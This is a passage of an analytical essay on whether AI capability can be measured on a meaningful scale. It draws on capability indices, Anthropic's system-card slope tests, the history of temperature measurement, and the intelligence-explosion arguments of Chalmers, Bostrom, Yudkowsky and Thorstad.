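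Researchers could test the two explanations with an index that uses the same mix of tests before and after 2024, or only benchmarks older than the models they score. The speed-up should shrink or disappear in that index if the change in benchmarks caused it, and remain if models really improved faster across the board. Researchers could also have judges rate how much reasoning each benchmark requires, then hold the proportion of reasoning constant over time. A long-running test of something other than programming and mathematics would be even better.

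All of these tests would have to use less data. Recent models score close to 100% on many benchmarks from before 2024, so an index restricted to those benchmarks would measure these models poorly. Lewis didn't refit the ECI on subsets because noisier data can make a trend vanish without refuting it.

Epoch AI's September update still links the break to reasoning models and doesn't discuss the steeper benchmarks. Epoch AI did concede in its April report that the speed-up may be limited to work that computers can check. One reader of Lewis's post commented that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because both can accept that models began to improve faster at mathematics and programming. They differ over whether an index weighted towards those skills shows that AI in general sped up.

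### Slope tests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic uses this kind of index to help judge how dangerous its models are. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic introduced a test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with that model in April 2026. The test divides the recent slope of a capability index by the earlier slope.

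The index is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company fitted two lines to the models that had advanced its frontier, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The ratio of the slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break was placed.

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI hadn't doubled the pace. Staff told interviewers that the advances behind the model came from human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research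 also needs compute to test ideas at scale. Several of the model's discoveries that were initially reported as major also turned out to be smaller.

The slope test assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of capability at Mythos Preview's level as it does lower down. If each point near the top represents half as much, a slope ratio of 2 becomes 1. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the model precisely, and it names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Lewis's objection applies here too, since outsiders can't check whether the internal benchmarks have shifted towards what the newest models do well.

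The test also ignores models that don't set a record. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic puts the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, scored only 1 point above the trend, but this didn't affect the slope ratio because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview.

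In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again found no dramatic acceleration that it could attribute to AI, either on the index or in its internal measures. In September, it scored Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169. That interval is as wide as nine or ten months of progress at the earlier pace, so one model's score is enough to detect only a very large change in pace. The score was above the historical trend, which still counts as a speed-up, but it was roughly in line with the trend since Mythos Preview, which Anthropic took to mean that progress had not accelerated further.

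Anthropic gives more weight to another finding, that Mythos 5.1 doesn't seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. That judgement doesn't depend on any scale having equal intervals.

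## Whether one scale could be the right one

METR's test results form a straight line on one scale and a curve that stays nearly flat and then rises steeply on another. If one of those were the true scale of intelligence, the plot on that scale would show how fast AI is improving. Felten hoped that chess had a natural scale of this kind. Temperature is a better precedent, because early thermometers disagreed much as measures of AI do now, and physicists eventually settled on one scale.

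### How thermometers came to agree

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, include readings from three thermometers that all show 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

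Suppose a pot warms over four hours so that the mercury thermometer rises 25 degrees every hour. The alcohol thermometer rises by 22, 22, 26 and 30 degrees, and the water thermometer by 5, 21, 31 and 43. The warming is steady on the mercury scale, speeds up a little on the alcohol scale and speeds up a lot on the water scale.

One cannot find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the mixture's temperature. On a scale where water boils at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. Mercury came closest, but De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming.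 John Dalton later rejected that assumption, and nobody could check it without a thermometer they already trusted.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, mercury in ordinary glass read 354 and mercury in crystal read 360.5. Two air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls this kind of agreement a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Failing the test can rule a thermometer out, but passing it doesn't show that the thermometer's degrees represent equal steps in temperature.

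William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, finally defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. Thomson used the theory of an ideal heat engine, which takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to a cold body. On the scale Thomson proposed in 1848, a unit of heat that falls by one degree always yields the same amount of work. In 1854 Thomson proposed a different scale, on which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat the engine takes in to the heat it gives out:

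T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

This became the kelvin scale. On it, the engine turns a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. That fraction depends only on the ratio of the temperatures, so equal steps on the 1848 scale are equal ratios on the 1854 scale, which makes the first scale the logarithm of the second. A body that goes from 200 to 400 kelvin and then from 400 to 800 in the same amount of time warms at an increasing rate on the 1854 scale but at a steady rate on the 1848 one.

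So even with a good theory, physicists produced two absolute temperature scales, and the same growth can have a different shape on each. They had good reasons to choose the second. It makes the gas laws simple, and by Thomson and Joule's figures in the NYU notes, it matches the air thermometer to within half a degree from 0 to 300 °C. On the first scale, 200 °C on the air thermometer is about 180.

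Real gases aren't ideal, so physicists still had to correct gas thermometers using data collected with gas thermometers. They estimated a correction from the uncorrected readings, recalibrated the instrument and could then repeat the process. This apparently circular method works if the corrections keep shrinking and readings from different gases converge. Machin's *Evolution of temperature measurement* dates the convergence of practical and theoretical thermometry to the late 1880s and early 1900s, decades after Thomson's definitions.

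Philosophers disagree about what this success means. The physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which temperature intervals are equal until people choose a standard. According to *Measurement in Science*, realists reply that if measurement were only convention, it would be hard to explain why scientists try to reduce error and why different methods so often give similar results. The realist argument relies on this agreement between methods, and measures of intelligence have so far shown little of it.

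### What a natural scale of intelligence would need

The history suggests three tests for a natural scale. It should make many laws simple, independent instruments should agree on it, and ideally there should be a way to add amounts.

AI research has some simple laws. Gregory Lewis writes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the scaling laws for loss look fairly lawlike, and he wonders whether effective compute hints at something like the ideal heat engine. AI models are also easier to study than people, since they don't get tired and researchers can reset them. But one simple law isn't enough to choose a scale, because a law that is logarithmic for an index is an equally simple power law for the index's exponential. The 1854 temperature scale was adopted because it fitted a whole body of physics, and nothing comparable yet connects the regularities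 in AI.

Agreement between instruments can be good evidence even when none of them has a secure basis. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to the NYU notes on Chang, the rival methods for high temperatures were each as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. The logarithm of METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also agree fairly well. But both use the logistic curve and rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement may partly reflect what they share. A stricter test would be to build two indices from separate sets of benchmarks, with different curves, and check whether they give the same relative gaps between models. Lewis adds that AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water to anchor its scales.

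Addition is the hardest test for a scale to pass. Laying two rods end to end adds their lengths, but putting two mediocre mathematicians together doesn't produce the ability of a great one. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that nobody could measure sensations in this fundamental way, because one can't lay them end to end. Temperature also fails the test, since pouring together two buckets of water at 20 °C gives water at 20 °C.

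### Conjoint measurement

In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that order alone can sometimes determine the intervals between things, even when there is no way to add the things together. Their theory, called conjoint measurement, applies when two factors jointly produce a third, as an AI model and its thinking time determine how good its answer is. Suppose judges rank nine answers from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Here are two possible results.

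| Model | Ranking P: short time | Medium | Long | Ranking Q: short time | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

In both rankings, a better model always helps, and so does more time. Ranking P fits a sum of one value for the model and one for the time. If the models are worth 0, 1 and 2 and the times are worth 0, 1.5 and 3, the nine totals come out in the same order as the ranking.

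No values can do this for ranking Q. Model A with medium time beats B with short time, so going from short to medium time is worth more than going from A to B. B with long time beats C with medium time, so going from medium to long time is worth more than going from B to C. Going from short to long time must therefore be worth more than going from A to C, which means A with long time should beat C with short time. But in ranking Q, A with long time loses to C with short time, 4 to 5. The ranking therefore violates double cancellation, a condition psychologists use to test whether data support more than an ordering.

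Comparing three models at three times doesn't determine the exact sizes of the gaps, but exact trade-offs between model and time would. Suppose B with one minute does as well as A with ten, and C with one minute does as well as B with ten. Moving from A to B and moving from B to C then each make up for a cut from ten minutes to one, so the two steps are equal. The same pattern has to hold at other times, so if B with ten minutes matches A with a hundred, C with ten must match B with a hundred. When enough conditions like these hold, the result is an interval scale.

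However, the same rankings fit equally well if the values multiply instead of add. Replacing each value v in the example with 2^v turns every sum into a product and keeps the nine answers in order, but the models' values become 1, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2. If the models came out a year apart, growth is now exponential instead of linear. The standard physical example has the same ambiguity. The volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature in kelvin divided by its pressure. Assuming that the values add therefore gives the logarithm of the kelvin temperature, which is Thomson's 1848 scale, while assuming that they multiply gives the kelvin scale up to a power.

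Both versions agree about whether each generation of models makes up for more thinking time than the last. Such an increase would be a well-defined kind of speed-up, which is a good reason to collect such data. But models differ in how well they use extra time, which could easily break the pattern, and real rankings contain noise. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a capability score from item response theory only as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. Lewis warns, much as Michell did, that a good fit proves little if researchers chose the benchmarks because they fit.

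### Rough intervals without units

Perhaps gaps in intelligence can be meaningful without a precise scale. Lewis gives the example of democracy. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea. The second gap is clearly much larger than the first, even though nobody has a unit of democracy. Many social sciences work with comparisons like this.

The same approach works for AI when the gaps are very unequal. Few people would deny that language models improved more between GPT-2 and GPT-4 than between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With enough comparisons of this kind, researchers could say whether progress was speeding up. The comparisons would have to be consistent: if the gap from A to B is larger than the gap from D to E, and the gap from B to C is larger than the gap from E to F, then the gap from A to C must be larger than the gap from D to F.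 Researchers could test this by asking many users to compare pairs of gaps.

I would expect clear answers for big differences only.

The dispute about 2024 concerns a change in pace of roughly a factor of two, which may be too small for people to judge reliably.

People's impressions of ability could also be systematically compressed. In 1860 Gustav Fechner assumed that just noticeable differences between sounds or lights are equal steps of sensation, and found that sensation then rises with the logarithm of the stimulus. Lewis concedes that intuitions about ability might work the same way, in which case progress that feels steady would really be exponential. But then a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would also have improved by many orders of magnitude, and an AI system a hundred times better than the average expert might still be far from superhuman. The analogy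 is also limited because physicists can measure the energy of light and sound separately from the sensation, while finding the quantity behind impressions of intelligence is the original problem.

### Doing without general capability

Suppose two people agree about which tasks every model can do, how reliably, at what cost and since when, but one says that capability grew linearly and the other says exponentially. They expect the same results from every future test, so it is hard to see what they still disagree about. On the deflationary view, they disagree only about words, and "general capability" is a loose label for many particular abilities.

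Lewis is very sympathetic to this view but doesn't fully accept it. If every definition were a convention, none could be wrong, yet some clearly are. Someone who defines musicianship as how fast a person can play the notes has misunderstood musicianship. So some measures of a vague concept can be bad even if no single measure is best.

Lewis recommends replacing general questions with specific ones where possible. For example, to judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, one can look at incidents, insurance premiums, newly found vulnerabilities and tests of hacking ability. These measures are all imperfect, but they concern things people care about. For questions about AI as a whole, Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary.

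Lizka Vaintrob gave similar advice about benchmarks in February 2026. Most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks, and their designers' choices stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Vaintrob recommends checking whether a benchmark has natural units before interpreting the size of a gain. If it doesn't, Vaintrob advises using it only to rank models loosely or record milestones, and not to extend its trend line or measure how far AI has come towards human-level ability.

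When FrontierMath had 300 problems, a gain of 20 percentage points meant 60 more problems solved. The model might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have learned one skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems, and the score alone doesn't show which. Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. If one solves 40% of the easier problems and 20% of the hardest, and another solves 60% and 5%, neither is obviously better at mathematics.

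Vaintrob thinks combining many benchmarks may not help much because they share biases. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as three independent ones. Vaintrob suggests comparing models' outputs side by side and tracking how people use AI, and is less worried about measures that estimate real quantities, such as productivity gains, the profits of AI agents and METR's time horizon. Lewis would accept that the time horizon has real units but deny that they are units of capability, so the two disagree mainly about how much it helps for a measure to have natural units.

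### Whether there is a single order

All these proposals assume at least that systems can be ranked by intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to do this in general. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Very many goals and environments are possible, and nothing determines how much each should count. One set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible would give it a very different score. Without a linear ordering, they conclude, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

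Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar to people. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no human would make. On a single scale, that error looks like proof of low intelligence. They compare it to an optical illusion, which reveals a blind spot in human vision without showing that humans are stupid.

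Their argument is strongest when the minds being compared are very different. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it scores higher under any positive weighting of the tasks. Successive versions of an AI model often come close to this, but a person and a language model don't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible standard. But even when the order is clear, the growth rate depends on the weights, as it does with Chollet's measure.

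The main evidence for a single dimension is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, 96 of which had scores on all 12. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Earlier studies reviewed by Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. By comparison, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of cognitive tests, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The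 Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

Part of this pattern comes from models improving over time. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because both increase as children grow up. Similarly, Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%.

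The single factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 92% before reasoning models arrived to 64% afterward, but the first figure comes from only eight models and the second from only four. Zhu provides better evidence by predicting models' scores on a benchmark from their scores on the others. Several factors predicted better than one under the linear methods that fitted best, but worse than one under methods based on decision trees.

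Strong correlations don't show that a single capacity causes the scores. They could also arise because models share much of their training data, companies try to improve many skills at once, and many benchmarks measure the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its single factor partly to this overlap between tests. The tests also cover only a small part of the goals and environments that Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind, so today's language models may have a fairly stable order on today's benchmarks even if minds in general have no such order.

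That order would still not be enough to calculate a growth rate. Zhu's average of 0.79 is a rank correlation, calculated only from the order of the models on each benchmark.

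## What the arguments for and against an explosion assume about measurement

Most people who argue about an intelligence explosion don't say what scale they have in mind, but they use phrases such as "10% more intelligent" and "linear gains", which are meaningful only on some kinds of scale.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument that machines will get from AI+ to AI++ has three premises. Let δ be the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator.

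| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| If there is AI+, there is a first machine more intelligent than its creator | a ranking |
| Each machine creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ | comparisons between gaps |
| Enough steps of this size add up to AI++ | an interval scale |

Someone could reject the third premise by denying that the steps ever add up to enough to reach AI++. Chalmers suggests avoiding this objection by making δ a ratio and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The argument then requires intelligence to be measurable on a ratio scale.

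The second premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At that rate, machines reach 100 times the human level in 49 generations. If returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, machines never get more than about 21% above the starting level.

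In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers called this thesis the key issue and regretted that none of them had focused on it. In his commentary, the AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that the argument's definitions rule out gains smaller than δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether machines can keep making gains that large. Answering that question requires comparing the sizes of gains.

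The 2012 reply also words the thesis differently from the percentage version, saying that an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the systems designed. Suppose successive machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1, so that each gains 10%. The base-10 logarithms of these scores are 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. Each step on the logarithmic scale is 0.041, so the version with a constant δ holds, but the percentage gains shrink from 2.07% to 2.03% to 1.99%. In percentage terms, returns are constant on the first scale and diminishing on the second. "100 times the human level" is also a different target on each scale, reached after 49 generations on the first and 4,784 on the second.

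Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. Intuition can probably rule out some absurd scales, and it supports big comparisons, such as between a person and a mouse. But the argument depends on the difference between a 10% gain in intelligence and a 5% one, which intuition probably can't detect.

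We can also make the thesis true for any single line of machines by rescaling, so the thesis is a claim about the world only if we chose the scale for some reason other than to make it true.

Chalmers's main evidence is the example of Alan Turing. He says a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this single case comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. He also objects that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

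The example also has a measurement problem. The thesis compares the designers' abilities with those of their designs, so "small" and "large" must refer to the same scale. Turing's computer couldn't design anything, so on a scale of design ability it presumably scores zero, the same as no design at all. If we judge designers by their results instead, Turing's advantage over the average person was as large as the difference in those results. Thorstad similarly says that Turing's work might be evidence of an ability far above the average.

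A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion by suggesting that a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at all teaching, could train even better teachers and so start a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. His doubt is sensible, but neither "10% better at teaching" nor "10% more intelligent" has an agreed meaning.

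### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's argument, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities.

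The equation holds on every smooth scale because changing the unit of intelligence also changes recalcitrance. If I is intelligence and R is recalcitrance, replacing I with a new score f(I) changes recalcitrance to R/f′(I). Suppose a system improves four times, and each improvement takes 100 researcher-years. The table shows the effort per point on three scales.

| Improvement in the original score x | Effort per point of x | Effort per point of √x | Effort per point of 2^x |
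|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 241 | 50 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 315 | 25 |
| 3 to 4 | 100 | 373 | 12.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 100 | 424 | 6.25 |

The machines and the costs are the same in every column, but recalcitrance stays constant in the first, rises in the second and falls in the third.

The forecast depends on how recalcitrance changes. Benthall assumes that optimization power rises linearly with intelligence, since an intelligent system can work on itself. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, growth levels off at a constant number of points a year, and Benthall concludes that there is no explosion. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, as in Bostrom's fastest model, growth is hyperbolic. But measured on a logarithmic scale, intelligence in the exponential case also rises by a constant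 number of points a year, and recalcitrance rises exactly as fast as optimization power.

Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance comes from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while the effort put into it stays constant, each new unit of capacity must take less effort to add than the last. Thorstad replies that effort did not stay constant. According to an economic study he cites, a doubling required 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that hardware recalcitrance has been increasing.

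The effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip has increased, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, and optimization power to intelligence, these figures would give hyperbolic growth with an exponent φ of about 1.8, even after Thorstad's correction. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on his other objection, that intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to hardware, which is a claim about the scale on which intelligence is measured.

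MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends Bostrom against the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had accused him in a review of treating intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single well-defined value. The reply quotes Bostrom as saying that his equations are "intended for illustration only" and that abilities could instead be represented in many dimensions. Bostrom also wrote that if we somehow knew that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

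MIRI adds that vague quantities can still support useful predictions. A Sumerian merchant who saw the first writing could have predicted that society's "knowledge level" would rise at an accelerating pace, and been roughly right without a unit of knowledge. This is a good defence of the qualitative claim that AI systems that help improve AI create a feedback loop. It doesn't support numbers such as intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, and the merchant could not have used "knowledge level" to tell exponential growth from hyperbolic growth.

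### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares an intelligence explosion with the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. When Enrico Fermi's team raised k from just below 1 to 1.0006, the reaction became self-sustaining and doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asks whether improvements in thinking, reinvested in further improvements, can also have a k above 1. Neutrons can be counted, so everyone agrees on what k = 1 means. But the 10% steps in the earlier example are constant on one scale of intelligence and shrink on another, so k would be 1 or less than 1 depending on the scale.

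Yudkowsky sets out an argument for a "fizzle", in which k is well below 1. In most tasks known to computer science, performance rises only linearly when computing power rises exponentially, so w units of work improve performance by log(w). If an AI reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), and the series soon stops rising. With a million units of work and base-10 logarithms, the first return is 6 and the second is about 6.000003.

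This result requires adding 6 points of performance to a million units of work, as if a point and a unit were equivalent. If each extra point instead let the AI do ten times as much work, reinvestment would produce large gains. The logarithm therefore can't show that progress will fizzle out unless we also know how much work an extra point of performance makes possible.

The opposing argument in the same paper relies on human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in ability evidently don't require exponentially more evolution. But this conclusion assumes the second gain in intelligence wasn't much smaller than the first, and ranking the three by intelligence can't establish that.

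### Thorstad's argument from slow returns

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows less than proportionally with quantities like processing speed and memory. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require faster-than-exponential growth in computing capacity. His main evidence is Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which compared performance with computing power in five fields.

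| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
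| Oil | success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The evidence is much thinner for some fields than for others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract computing figures from only five. For oil, they left out three of the four companies they had planned to study because the data were too sparse or unreliable. They also adjusted for a fall of 14 percentage points a year in the drilling success rate, since companies drill the easiest wells first. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, this would raise the success rate by 228 points, which makes sense only as an offset to the downward trend.

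The researchers emphasize that economists usually expect a power law, in which multiplying an input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. They found instead that exponential increases in computing power brought linear gains. In chess, as with Felten's figures, the linear gain in Elo is also a power law for the odds of winning, which rise roughly as computing power raised to 0.6. The Go ratings come from ranks and handicap stones, so the conversion to odds may not apply to them.

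The other three measures have more natural units, but they have limits. A forecast can't have an error below zero, a predicted structure can't score above 100 for how well it matches the real one, and no more than 100% of wells can succeed. None of these measures could have kept pace with exponential growth in computing power for long, however intelligent the systems became. Elo could have done so only if the odds of winning had grown doubly exponentially. Much of the consistency that impresses Thorstad therefore comes from the choice of measures.

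A reader in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, asked whether a computer that can calculate twice as many square roots as another in the same time is twice as smart, or smarter by a constant amount because it can forecast the weather a certain number of days further ahead.

Some of the study's results don't depend on the answer. By its fitted lines, a five-day forecast needs about 700 times the computing power of a three-day forecast to be equally accurate. As with effective compute, no rescaling changes that ratio. The ratio shows that better forecasts take far more computing power, but not that the forecasting system's intelligence grows slowly.

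Thorstad anticipates the objection that these measures are poor proxies for intelligence. He invites advocates to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and says that no plausible ones exist so far. METR's time horizon, published the year after his paper, has since grown exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess had been doing so for decades. The challenge is too easy to meet, because exponential growth on either measure is no better evidence that intelligence is growing exponentially than linear growth in Elo ratings is that it is growing linearly.

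Inferring the absence of an explosion from linear gains raises a further problem. Chess programs improved steadily after 1957, gaining an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, and went from novice level to a rating of 3547 in 2021. The highest rating any human had reached was 2882, and a player 665 points behind can expect to score about 2%. Yet 3547 is only 23% more than 2882. On a scale like Elo, linear growth can leave people far behind, while "a hundred times the human level" is out of reach. Thorstad takes his evidence of slow growth from scales like this one, but the hundredfold and thousandfold targets that make the growth look inadequate come from authors who had a different kind of scale in mind.

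### 33 million times more intelligent

Thorstad's other argument for sublinear growth concerns transistors. The best chips had 3,500 of them in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He says that anyone who accepts it must explain what they mean by "intelligence", and why intelligence in that sense would bring proportionate gains in design ability and almost godlike powers.

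The implausibility could mean either that the true figure is much smaller or that no such figure exists. Only the first would show that intelligence grows sublinearly.

An advocate of an intelligence explosion can choose a scale on which machine intelligence has already been growing exponentially, but a thousandfold increase on that scale may not be very impressive. If the scale shows a 33-million-fold gain over the last fifty years, another thousandfold gain is only ten doublings, or about twenty years of growth at the same pace. There is no obvious reason to expect that gain to produce a machine with godlike powers, so a prediction that it will needs a strong explanation.

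### Who has to supply the scale

Thorstad can therefore say that anyone who predicts explosive growth in intelligence must supply the scale. This reply succeeds against claims that use ratios. Loosemore and Goertzel's thousandfold target, Chalmers's 10% steps and Bostrom's doubling times all require a ratio scale, and none of these authors provides one. The reply is weaker against someone who predicts only that machines will far surpass people within a few years of starting to improve themselves. That prediction still requires a rough idea of what "far" means, but not percentages.

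Defenders can answer that Thorstad's scepticism depends on a scale too. He says that extraordinary claims, which he defines as those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. He considers it extraordinary to claim that intelligence will grow exponentially or hyperbolically for a sustained period. On an ordinal scale, however, any steadily rising history is exponential under some scoring and linear under another, so one can't assign a low probability to exponential growth without saying what is supposed to grow exponentially. Thorstad also cites the failed forecast of an infinite human population as a warning, but that forecast doesn't provide a base rate for intelligence, which nobody knows how to count.

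A commenter on *Summary*, a post about Thorstad's paper, doubts the low prior for a different reason. The commenter points to analyses that find the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, and argues that it isn't extraordinary to expect an old pattern to continue. The commenter admits that this wouldn't by itself imply a singularity in intelligence. Economic history can help set a prior for economic growth, but applying it to intelligence requires some link between economic growth and the growth of intelligence.

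The defenders' answer only partly succeeds, because Thorstad can restate his doubt without growth rates. He also describes the explosion as continuing until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. A rough comparison of these two enormous gaps is enough for someone to reasonably doubt that this will happen soon after machines begin to improve themselves. The prior is then about a particular outcome by a particular date, and the fact that most processes don't grow exponentially for long is much less relevant to it.

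Two of Thorstad's other reasons for doubt hardly depend on a scale of intelligence. One is that bottlenecks limit improvement. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be eliminated and the rest can't, the program can run at most ten times as fast. The other is physical constraints, such as the time it takes to build factories and power supplies. Both are about how long things take, so they would slow self-improvement however one measured the machines' intelligence.

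His remaining reason, that good ideas become harder to find, partly depends on the scale. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Drugs and dollars are both easy to count, but for AI one would have to decide which improvements count as equal. That choice matters greatly for transistors, where the same research became 18 times less productive if output is counted in doublings, but about 165,000 times more productive if it is counted in transistors.

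## Stating the explosion claim without an intelligence scale

Advocates of the explosion claim who can't supply a ratio scale for intelligence can try to state the claim without one. A good restatement has to hold under any monotone rescaling and still predict something extraordinary. Chalmers attempted one in the section "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence" of his 2010 paper.

### Capacities that amplify themselves

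Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. Systems with more of G are better at creating systems with more of G. H is a capacity people care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H the ability to do science. If people can create a machine that programs better than they do, and that machine can create a better one still, programming ability explodes and scientific ability rises with it. Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, concedes that a restatement of this kind may be possible.

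In the formal version, every system gets a positive number for G. The numbers only have to rank the systems correctly, so this looks like an ordinal scale. Let G′(a) be the highest value of G among all the systems that a can create. G amplifies itself if people can create a system with more G than they have and if, among that system and its descendants, more G always brings at least a proportionate increase in G′:

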